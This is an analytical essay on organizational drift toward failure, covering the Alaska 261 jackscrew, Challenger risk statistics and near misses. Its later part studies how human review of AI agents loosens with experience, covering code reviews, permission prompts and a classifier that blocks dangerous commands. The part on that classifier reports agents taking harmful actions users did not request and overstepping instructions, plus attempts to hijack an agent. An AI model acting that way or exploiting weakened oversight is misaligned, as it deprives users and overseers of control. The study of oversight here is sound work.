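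Nizar and colleagues adapted the simulation to shipping companies, whose managers on shore often do not know what shortcuts an overworked crew is taking. They ran it 100 times for each of several periods. Over 15 simulated years, companies averaged 13.1 accidents if their managers knew about only some of the shortcuts, and 7.8, or 41 per cent fewer, if they knew about all of them. But the drift continued even with full knowledge, and accidents per year doubled from 0.26 in the one-year runs to 0.52 in the 15-year runs.

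The numbers have no real-world meaning, because Nizar and colleagues chose the values from theory and did not fit them to any company's records. The simulations show that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not whether real organizations meet those assumptions. The best-documented real case is an airline.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after the mechanism that adjusts its horizontal tail failed. An electric motor turned a long screw, called a jackscrew, which moved a nut up and down to tilt the tail. The thread of the nut carried about 5,000 pounds (2,300 kilograms). Without enough grease the thread wore away, and if it wore through, the pilots could no longer control the aircraft.

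When Douglas launched the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. After a year of service, the thread was wearing much faster than expected, so Douglas also recommended a regular measurement of the wear. Dekker traces what happened to both intervals:

| Year | Greasing, in flight hours | Wear check, in flight hours |
|---|---|---|
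| 1960s (recommended) | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 (2,500 before the change) |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Several of these changes had little to do with the jackscrew. Airlines group maintenance jobs into large scheduled checks, so changing how often a check happens affects every job in it. In 1987 the interval for one such check increased from 350 to 500 hours. Mechanics greased the jackscrew at every other check, so the time between greasings increased from 700 to 1,000 hours.

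The wear check lost its flight-hour limit in 1988, and in 1996 greasing became a separate task, due every eight months regardless of flight hours. The lack of flight-hour limits matters more than Dekker's account suggests. The 1996 change lengthened the time between wear checks by only 15 per cent, from 26 months to 30, but the flight hours between them rose by almost half. On these figures, most of the rise in flight hours came from aircraft flying more each month, which no committee had to approve because the limit was set only in months.

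Dekker uses local rationality to explain why the extensions were approved. This is the principle that a decision was reasonable given what the person making it knew, wanted and was under pressure to do at the time. The airline could measure the hours it saved by keeping an aircraft in service, but it had more trouble measuring what it was giving up, because nobody required technicians to record the wear they found and the manufacturer had shown no interest in the figures.

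A technician was in this position at the last wear check on the accident aircraft, in Oakland in 1997. The gap between nut and screw measured 0.040 inches (about a millimetre), the most the rules allowed, so the aircraft could legally stay in service. Oakland had no replacement parts in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, after another check had found a smaller gap, the airline released the aircraft.

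The regulator had agreed to the longer wear-check intervals, and Dekker writes of them, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." His own paper shows that this would be far too generous a description of the whole case. The airline measured wear with a single home-made fixture that was nowhere near the manufacturer's specifications, and readings varied widely. The jackscrew from the wreck showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

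The longer intervals help explain why this apparently ordinary lapse in maintenance could be so dangerous. Missing one service leaves a part without grease for 600 hours if mechanics grease it every 300 hours, but for 5,100 hours if they grease it every 2,550. Over 30 years, the industry had used up the margin that would have covered a single missed service.

The steps weren't all small, either. The wear-check interval doubled in 1985. The greasing interval had at least doubled by then, but it may have risen gradually, as Dekker gives no figures for the two decades in between. As with the O-rings, the first concession on the wear check was proportionally the largest.

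### Five features and the claim of emergence

Dekker's 2011 book generalizes from cases like this. Engineering Ideas' *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a set of reader's notes, lists five features of drift, and each has a counterpart in the Alaska case:

- Scarce resources and competition drive it. An aircraft in the hangar earns nothing.
- It happens in small steps, and success at one step is no guarantee of safety at the next.
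- It depends heavily on early conditions. The older DC-8 had two jackscrews, while the MD-80 had one with a tube inside it as a backup, and the tube failed too.
- It involves "unruly" technology, whose behaviour in use is uncertain. The thread wore faster than the designers had predicted.
- The structures that should protect the organization contribute to it, because they are under the same pressures. Regulators, manufacturers and airlines sat together on the committees that developed the maintenance guidance.

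Dekker concludes that the danger was emergent, meaning it belonged to the system as a whole and not to any of its parts. To find it, an investigator has to study how the decisions affected one another, and will not find a single faulty component or bad decision.

In its modest version, this means that risk depends on combinations of conditions. A long greasing interval, for example, is more dangerous when wear checks are also rare, the measuring tool is unreliable and nobody keeps the readings. Alaska 261 supports this version well. But Dekker also writes that emergent properties "cannot even be described meaningfully" in terms suited to the parts. Alaska 261 is evidence against this stronger claim, because an engineer could have seen from the jackscrew alone that the aircraft depended on one thread. The Zeebrugge ferry is a better example of emergence because its stability depended on several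 people's separate decisions about weight.

Dekker's paper also borrows a plainer description of drift from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She sees an organization as a set of levels, each of which places constraints on the one below and relies on feedback from it. Drift is the gradual loosening of those constraints, often because the feedback is too poor for anyone to notice the effect. This version is easier to use because an investigator can list the constraints and check when each one changed.

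### Drift, normalized deviance and practical drift

In normalization of deviance, a group sees a departure from what it expected and comes to accept it. The engineers at Douglas did nearly the opposite. When they learned that the thread was wearing too fast, they recommended an extra check. Over the following decades, other people weakened that check, mostly by rearranging schedules, and they had no new sign of danger to explain away. The official standard itself changed, so by 1996 the maintenance programme allowed an interval that would once have counted as a missed check. Dekker argues that this is why incident reports miss drift.

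Scott Snook developed a different account, "practical drift", from his study of the American helicopters shot down over Iraq. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes it as local units moving away from the central design as they adapt the rules to their own conditions. This can work for years, until units that have adapted in different ways have to act together and each assumes that the others are following the original plan.

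Alaska Airlines had both kinds of drift. Its mechanics greased the jackscrew at night, sometimes in the rain, through two small access panels, and they measured wear with a home-made tool. An auditor who compared their work with the manuals could have found at least the tool, but would have found nothing wrong with a 2,550-hour interval, because the manuals now allowed it. Detecting that kind of drift requires comparing the current manuals with the old ones.

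### Has Dekker misdescribed his rivals?

Dekker presents drift as an alternative to older models such as Reason's Swiss cheese, which he regards as static and as a product of the mechanical world view of Descartes and Newton. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, thinks this is a caricature. Hopkins is criticizing a later Dekker book, *Safety Differently*, but Dekker draws the same contrast throughout his paper on Alaska 261.

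Hopkins makes two good points. First, Newton's third law does not imply that every effect must have an equally large cause, although Dekker derives that idea from it. Pulling a trigger takes little force but can kill someone. Second, Reason's model does look beyond the final error to the latent failures behind it.

A narrower version of Dekker's complaint still holds. He concedes that models like Reason's identify the weaknesses that result from drift "very well", but objects that they do not show how the weaknesses build up. A picture of a slice with a hole in it does not explain how 700 hours became 2,550. Hopkins would answer that investigators who use the model go on to ask how the weaknesses built up, and many do. The two approaches are closer than Dekker's language suggests, and an investigator could use Reason's model to find the failed barriers and Rasmussen's to explain why they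 weakened.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) makes a similar accusation, that Hollnagel's Safety-II attacks a straw man, but she does not direct it at drift. Hopkins accuses her of doing the same to Reason. One of her arguments is relevant to Rasmussen's model. She denies that preventing accidents makes an organization less productive, because accidents are expensive and people work more efficiently when they aren't afraid of causing one. If she is right, the pressure for efficiency should push organizations away from the boundary.

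She may well be right over the life of an airline. But the people who set a maintenance interval see this month's savings, while the consequences of an accident may come years later and fall on someone else. For Rasmussen's gradient to operate, safety and efficiency only have to appear to conflict when people make the decision.

Stoop is the bluntest critic. His *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift "a mystifying construct" and argues that it ignores engineering design, democratic participation and the economic forces behind optimization. He has a fair point about design, because a second jackscrew might have made the greasing interval much less important, and talk of organizational complexity can distract from this. But his criticism about economics is hard to accept, since economic pressure is one of Rasmussen's two gradients and the first of Dekker's five features.

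### Who is responsible for drift?

If an accident results from normal people doing normal work, it is hard to say who should answer for it. This resembles Boisjoly's complaint that Vaughan had made puppets of the engineers. The safety commentator Robert Long objects to the drift metaphor for the opposite reason. He thinks it invites blame, because it implies that people strayed from a right course.

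Accepting local rationality doesn't mean excusing everything. It describes the mechanic with the head lamp well, since he had to work in the conditions he was given, but it works less well for a manufacturer that knew the thread wore faster than predicted and never asked to see the measurements. The omission may have been understandable, but somebody had the authority to collect the measurements and didn't, and it is reasonable to hold an organization responsible for that.

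Investigators should also check whether decisions were locally rational rather than assume it. An investigator who assumes that every decision seemed reasonable at the time will miss cases of knowing neglect, such as the one Perrow describes at Fukushima.

### Hindsight and falsifiability

The more serious problem is that the evidence comes from accidents. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that people find early warning signs after a disaster. Dekker criticizes investigators who discover holes in the defences only after an accident, but his own history of the jackscrew also starts from an accident.

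Suppose 1,000 departments like the imaginary one each make 100 changes under no pressure, so that each change is equally likely to move a department towards the boundary or away from it. By chance alone, about 28 will end up at least 20 steps closer to the boundary. If accidents happen only to those 28, investigators will study only histories that lead towards it, and may well conclude, wrongly, that some force was pushing the departments. Long similarly writes that accidents could just as well arise from "where we already are", with no drift at all.

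Hopkins defends hindsight for a limited purpose. He distinguishes a sufficient cause, which makes an outcome inevitable, from a necessary one, without which it would not have happened. Investigators who want to prevent the next accident need only necessary causes, and they can find these by looking back. This is a good defence of the Alaska 261 story as an explanation of one crash. It doesn't support the larger claim that organizations in general migrate towards danger, because one crash can't show what usually happens.

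The records of the changes are better evidence. Every change in Dekker's history of the airline's intervals either lengthened them or left them unchanged, which would be unlikely if the direction were random. But the changes were not independent, since both jobs depended on the same system of scheduled checks, and Dekker chose this airline because one of its aircraft had crashed. He does not compare it with other airlines that flew the same type of aircraft. If their intervals lengthened just as much and their jackscrews held, the drift would still be real but a much weaker predictor of disaster.

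Dekker also makes the theory hard to refute when he writes that "all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". No observation could count against this claim, because an organization that has an accident can be described as having drifted out of its envelope, and one that hasn't can be described as still drifting inside it.

A more specific version of the theory would be more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. It would predict that organizations loosen their checks more often than they tighten them when cost pressure is strong and skipping a check has no visible effect, and that this tendency is weaker where people quickly see the result of skipping one. Researchers could test this on organizations that have never had an accident, provided they can measure how the work is changing. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen found few research results of this kind.

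Measurement is still difficult, even for software, where records are plentiful. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, notes that many of the most useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total. When one share rises, others must fall, so a standard anomaly detector can flag a harmless trade-off as a build-up of risk. Engineers also keep changing the software's structure, so a model of its normal behavior may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

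## What a run of successes proves, and how to tell drift from learning

In both Vaughan's account and Dekker's, people come to believe that a practice is safe because it has worked so far. A run of successes is evidence of safety, and simple statistics can show how strong that evidence is. The evidence is usually weaker than people expect, though, and an organization that drifts also changes the conditions that made its past successes relevant.

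### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. If every flight carried the same risk *p* of losing the shuttle, and no flight affected another, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.12. Statisticians call that value the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher risk such a run would have been less than 5 per cent likely. For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same bound.

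The true risk was probably well below 12 per cent, but the flight record alone could not rule out a figure that high. NASA had declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, as the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* noted in 1988. The upper bound after four clean flights is 53 per cent.

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's 24 successful flights gave almost no indication of which estimate was right. A clean record was 79 per cent likely on the engineers' estimate and nearly certain on the managers', so it favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3. NASA would have needed about 300,000 clean flights to establish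 the managers' figure from the flight record alone.

Better evidence came from a range safety officer, who had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials set the count aside because those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. After the accident, NASA brought back formal risk analysis, which put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 100 launches.

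### A thousand clean AI outputs

An organization that uses AI collects successes much faster than NASA did. If reviewers check 1,000 outputs and find no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 0.3 per cent, which at 20,000 outputs a day still allows 60 faults daily. Lowering that bound to one fault a day would take about 60,000 clean outputs. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Lessons Learned Murphys Corollary* similarly warns test pilots that 18 events, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, carry a 17 per cent chance of at least one failure.

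Even these bounds are too favourable unless the outputs succeed or fail independently, conditions stay the same, and somebody would have noticed a fault.

The outputs are probably not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are 100 replies to each of ten kinds of customer query, and the model gets each kind either always right or always wrong. The organization has then run only ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of query types the model gets wrong is 26 per cent. Real models are less consistent than this, but 1,000 outputs will usually still provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

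Conditions change whenever the organization adopts a new version of the model or gives it a new kind of task. Even a small adjustment can matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job) can remove its safety features even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. The paper adds that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. Those developers would go on counting successes from a model they no longer use. NASA made a comparable mistake when it relied on 24 successful launches, none of them as cold as Challenger's.

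Unnoticed faults are simpler to allow for, as long as someone knows what share of faults reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.6 per cent, or 120 errors a day. A second AI model makes a poor reviewer if it has the same blind spots as the first, because it will miss the faults that the first one makes.

### Fine-tuning the odds

The calculations so far treat the risk as fixed, but Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that success itself changes it. In their account, engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting an operation as they try to learn from experience. The paper calls this "fine-tuning", in an older sense unrelated to AI. Repeated success makes everyone more confident that the next attempt will succeed, and people get used to the hazard. Each adjustment makes success a little less likely, and the process continues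 until something serious breaks.

A hypothetical example shows how drift can go unnoticed. Suppose an activity begins with a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure on each attempt, and after every ten successes someone removes a precaution, which doubles the risk. By the fiftieth attempt, the risk is 16 in 1,000. The organization still has a 73 per cent chance of completing all fifty attempts without a failure, and its staff could then cite fifty successes as a reason to remove the next precaution.

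Starbuck and Milliken's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because an audit or a minor failure can interrupt the process, and some adjustments make an operation safer. But their argument explains why a longer run of successes can go with a higher risk, which the usual calculation rules out by assumption.

### Feynman's charge of Russian roulette

Feynman found that the criteria in NASA's launch reviews often became gradually less strict, because reviewers accepted a risk on the grounds that earlier flights had survived it. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

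Feynman also criticized how NASA officials measured their safety margin. On the cold flight of January 1985, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers meant the beam not to crack. NASA's formula for predicting erosion fitted the data so loosely that a ring could easily erode twice as much as predicted.

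The shuttle's main engines had a similar history. The rule in aviation was to approve an engine for half the time that two samples had run without failure, and American regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's fuel pumps cracked, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, although two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA eventually counted only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the engines might be safe, since a crack takes time to grow, but he doubted that anyone knew it would always grow slowly enough.

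Vaughan rejects the comparison with roulette, because the engineers' own analysis and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly. She adds that NASA often postponed launches. It delayed Challenger's last flight three times and the mission before it seven times, and the same engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. These delays are strong evidence that they were not gambling to keep to a schedule.

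Vaughan and Feynman disagree less than they appear to. Vaughan describes what people believed, and Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, not that they lied about it. He criticized their reasoning, and Vaughan's reply does little to defend it, because it relies on the success of later missions, which Feynman thought was too weak as evidence. Normalization of deviance depends on people sincerely believing something that their evidence does not support.

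### Near misses that people count as successes

A near miss could correct this kind of reasoning if people took it as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that managers usually count such events as successes and so feel safer.

Dillon and Tinsley tested this in two studies. In one, people rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure, and they rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In the other, students managed the daily operations of a simulated vehicle for payoffs, using estimates of the damage to its wheels. Two groups saw the same failure data, and the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose riskier options. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that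 the extra paragraph lowered the risk the students felt without changing the risk they could calculate.

When the odds are uncertain, surviving a hazard should lower a person's estimate of the danger, but only slightly. Someone who thinks a hazard is equally likely to carry a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of disaster should estimate the risk at 5.5 per cent. After one escape, that estimate should fall to 5.3 per cent, which is hardly a reason to drop a precaution.

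*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports the same tendency with natural hazards. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, both risk professionals and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss involving a flood or hurricane. Expertise does not seem to prevent this, and how people interpret the near miss may matter more. Dillon explains on PreventionWeb that the same event can make a threat look serious or irrelevant. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city was nearly destroyed or that it is resilient.

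Most of this research used invented scenarios, and people who read about a storm may behave differently from people who have to pay for shutters. It also tested individuals, not organizations. But the participants had no launch schedule to keep and no superiors to please, so people evidently make the mistake even without the pressures that Vaughan and Rasmussen describe, which would presumably make it worse.

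### When loosening a check is right

A long enough run of clean reviews can justify cutting back on a check. Suppose reviewing one AI output costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of faults, and an escaped error costs $1,000. The review pays for itself only if more than 0.6 per cent of outputs are faulty. After 1,000 clean reviews, the upper bound on the fault rate is just under 0.4 per cent, allowing for the faults that reviewers miss. If the assumptions behind that bound hold, reviewing every output would waste money. If an escaped error costs $50,000, however, the organization would need about 30,000 clean reviews to justify reviewing less.

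NASA also learned from its engine failures. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the main engines, 13 in the first half and three in the second. If the failure rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few failures in the second half would have been about 1 per cent. Engineers had built special test rigs, inspected the engines for clues and fixed many of the causes. The same programme was also loosening its rule on cracked blades, so an organization can learn and drift at the same time, even with a single machine.

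### Five questions for telling drift from learning

The histories of the O-rings, the foam and the jackscrew suggest five questions that an investigator can ask before any accident has happened:

1. **Was there a prior standard?** NASA's design allowed no erosion at all. The standard has to be old enough, too. UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) describes how NASA gradually forgot the lesson of Challenger as deadlines became more important. Someone who compared each year only with the year before could have missed this.
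2. **Did it loosen in steps?** Alaska Airlines went from greasing the jackscrew every 700 flight hours to every 2,550 in four steps, and never had to defend the whole change at once.
3. **Did silence count as evidence?** People may justify a looser standard by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong, when they have run no test that could have shown otherwise.
4. **Did insiders see it as normal?** One sign is that official warnings stop alarming anyone. At NASA, where "catastrophe" was a routine category, Vaughan found that people who were really worried talked about having "a long day" or "a bad day".
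5. **Did the bodies meant to object move too?** NASA's launch reviews approved the erosion again and again. Outside safety regulators were independent but inspected infrequently, and they heard of a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious.

An organization that is learning well could answer yes to four of these questions, so the questions alone can't distinguish drift from learning. Such an organization might extend a maintenance interval in steps, after careful tests and with the regulator's agreement, until everyone regards the new interval as normal. Only the third question points clearly to drift, and it leads to the question that should decide the matter, which is whether the evidence would have looked different if the margin had been shrinking.

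The jackscrew's flight history could not show whether the part was getting worse, because without a record of the wear, a healthy thread and a failing one would both have produced years of uneventful flights. The O-rings' history could show it, since the erosion was visible, but engineers accepted it. The main engines' history could also show it, because a worsening engine would have failed more often in the second half, provided that NASA counted failures the same way throughout.

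Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching note based on a 1989 statistical paper about the shuttle, shows students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. A chart of only the damaged flights cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely, because it leaves out the flights that came back undamaged.

A company that revises its AI safety policy or relaxes its human review can ask whether its evidence would look different if it were drifting rather than learning. Suppose reviewers used to reject 4 per cent of an AI's drafts and now reject 1 per cent. The model may be making a quarter as many faults, or the reviewers may be catching only a quarter of them. The rejection rate would be the same in both cases, so a manager can't use it as proof of improvement. A careful second check of approved drafts could show which explanation is right, because if the reviewers are the cause, about 3 per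 cent of those drafts will be faulty.

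## Human review of AI outputs that loosens with success

When reviewers reject fewer of an AI's drafts, the AI may have improved, but the reviewers may also have become less careful, because people tend to watch a machine less closely when it is reliable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Someone with this bias may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Automation complacency is the related tendency to stop monitoring a machine because it usually works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both tendencies to how people divide their limited attention.

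In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in airport luggage. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. If it carries over to reviewing AI outputs, people reviewing an AI that makes fewer errors could catch a smaller share of them, even if they try just as hard as before.

### The argument and its limits

These effects suggest that human review will loosen wherever AI works well:

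1. The AI is usually right, so most checks find nothing.
2. Each check costs time, and everyone notices the cost immediately.
3. As the AI improves, faults become rarer.
4. People pay less attention when they seldom find a fault, so the catch rate falls.
5. Escaped errors, the faults that get past review, come to light late or in someone else's department, so reviewers don't learn that they are missing more.

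Skipping a check on an AI's output saves time and has no visible effect, as Rasmussen argued about layered defences. Review can loosen without anyone seeing an anomaly and explaining it away, so the process is closer to Dekker's drift than to Vaughan's five steps.

The first three premises are hard to dispute for a good AI. The argument depends most on the fourth. Whether the fifth holds depends on the work, since a bug that crashes a program is noticed quickly, while a badly chosen security setting may go unnoticed for years.

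Even if all five premises hold, the number of escaped errors may not rise. Their share of all outputs is *f* × (1 − *c*), where *f* is the fault rate and *c* is the catch rate. Suppose an AI gets 5 per cent of its outputs wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faults, so 1 per cent of outputs are escaped errors. If a new model halves the fault rate but the catch rate drops to 40 per cent, the share of escaped errors rises to 1.5 per cent. But once the fault rate falls below 1 per cent, the share is lower than at the start even without any review.

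So the argument is strongest where the AI improves only moderately, where one rare fault can do great damage, or where the volume of work grows faster than its quality. Volume is already a concern for AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure of systems with many agents.

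### What 11,429 code reviews show

On GitHub, a site where developers share code, people propose changes to a program by submitting pull requests. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. They wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025.

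Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later one. Dividing the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience gives a larger contrast:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
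| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The change is statistically clear but small. The average reviewer's approval rate rose by 6.1 percentage points from the first half to the second, about a quarter of the standard deviation across reviewers (Cohen's *d* = 0.25). Just over half of the reviewers approved more often, 28 per cent approved less often and the rest did not change. Even in the last tenth of the reviews, fewer than half were approvals, so most reviewers were not rubber-stamping.

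For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. Between January and July, approval of the agents' work rose from 30.7 to 41.7 per cent. Approval of people's work fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These are monthly figures for the whole group, because only 26 people had reviewed enough in both periods to compare individually.

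Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out that the agents got better, which would produce the same divergence. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the dataset doesn't directly measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues concede that if the agents improved, approving more of their work was rational.

Yu and colleagues still think habituation is the more likely explanation, because a reviewer's approvals rose with the number of reviews already done and hardly at all with the date. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each person's review count rises as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Developers may also learn with experience which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which would improve the code they review.

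They also point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Reviewers mainly comment on problems, though, so better code would also attract fewer comments. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue grew, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. The rise in approvals was clearly above zero for only one agent, GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For reviewers of Devin, the next largest group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise was −0.8 to 8.3 points.

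*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but weakens the case for habituation a little further. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments did not get noticeably worse. Their average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words, and there was no steady decline in how varied their vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often they referred to specific code or how often they asked for something to be done.

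People's later comments did differ from their earlier ones when compared using a language model that represents each comment as a point in space. The differences had no common direction, and a change in what the code was about could have caused them. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* calls defect rates after approval the cleanest test, but the dataset doesn't include them. The two papers show that reviewers approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, but not whether they also caught a smaller share of its faults.

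### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

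Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company infers that experienced users are doing "some form of active monitoring" and argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every action, as long as people can intervene when it matters.

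This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase would happen however closely people watched. Most interruptions had little to do with catching a fault. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and others from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

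Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led the agent to take about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. If new users resemble novices and long-standing users resemble experts in this respect, long-standing users would interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with about 1 for new users, even though they interrupt 9 per cent of turns rather than 5.

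The approval figures are also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 per cent. Most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer might also approve 97 per cent of them. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they evidently still exercise judgement when the choice seems worth their attention.

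Other figures suggest that many users wanted to stop seeing the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### People against an automated check

Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier examines actions that could do harm and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic says that in earlier tests, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

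The most informative test used 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

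The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is much better evidence for the fourth premise than the GitHub reviews, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous and the AI had no chance to improve in the meantime. The decline is consistent with both fatigue and the low-prevalence effect, which the experiment can't separate because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the switch at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

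Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. They should have caught about 16 if people and the classifier had missed commands independently, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding a tired human behind the classifier as defence in depth would therefore have raised the combined catch rate by less than one percentage point.

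Anthropic designed this comparison and sells the product that did better in it. It brought in two outside firms for testing, but neither compared the classifier with human reviewers. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped cut its miss rate on them from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent with hidden instructions and failed every time. The other comparison with human review also came from Anthropic. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

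The testers were also a weak comparison because they had no code of their own to lose. Developers guarding a live database would presumably check more carefully, although they have also clicked through far more prompts. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action, and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment shows that the classifier does much better than habitual clicking, which is a lower standard than careful review.

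### Experiments with doctors

Medical experiments have the advantage that the researchers know the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a standard measure of automation bias, which is how often people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

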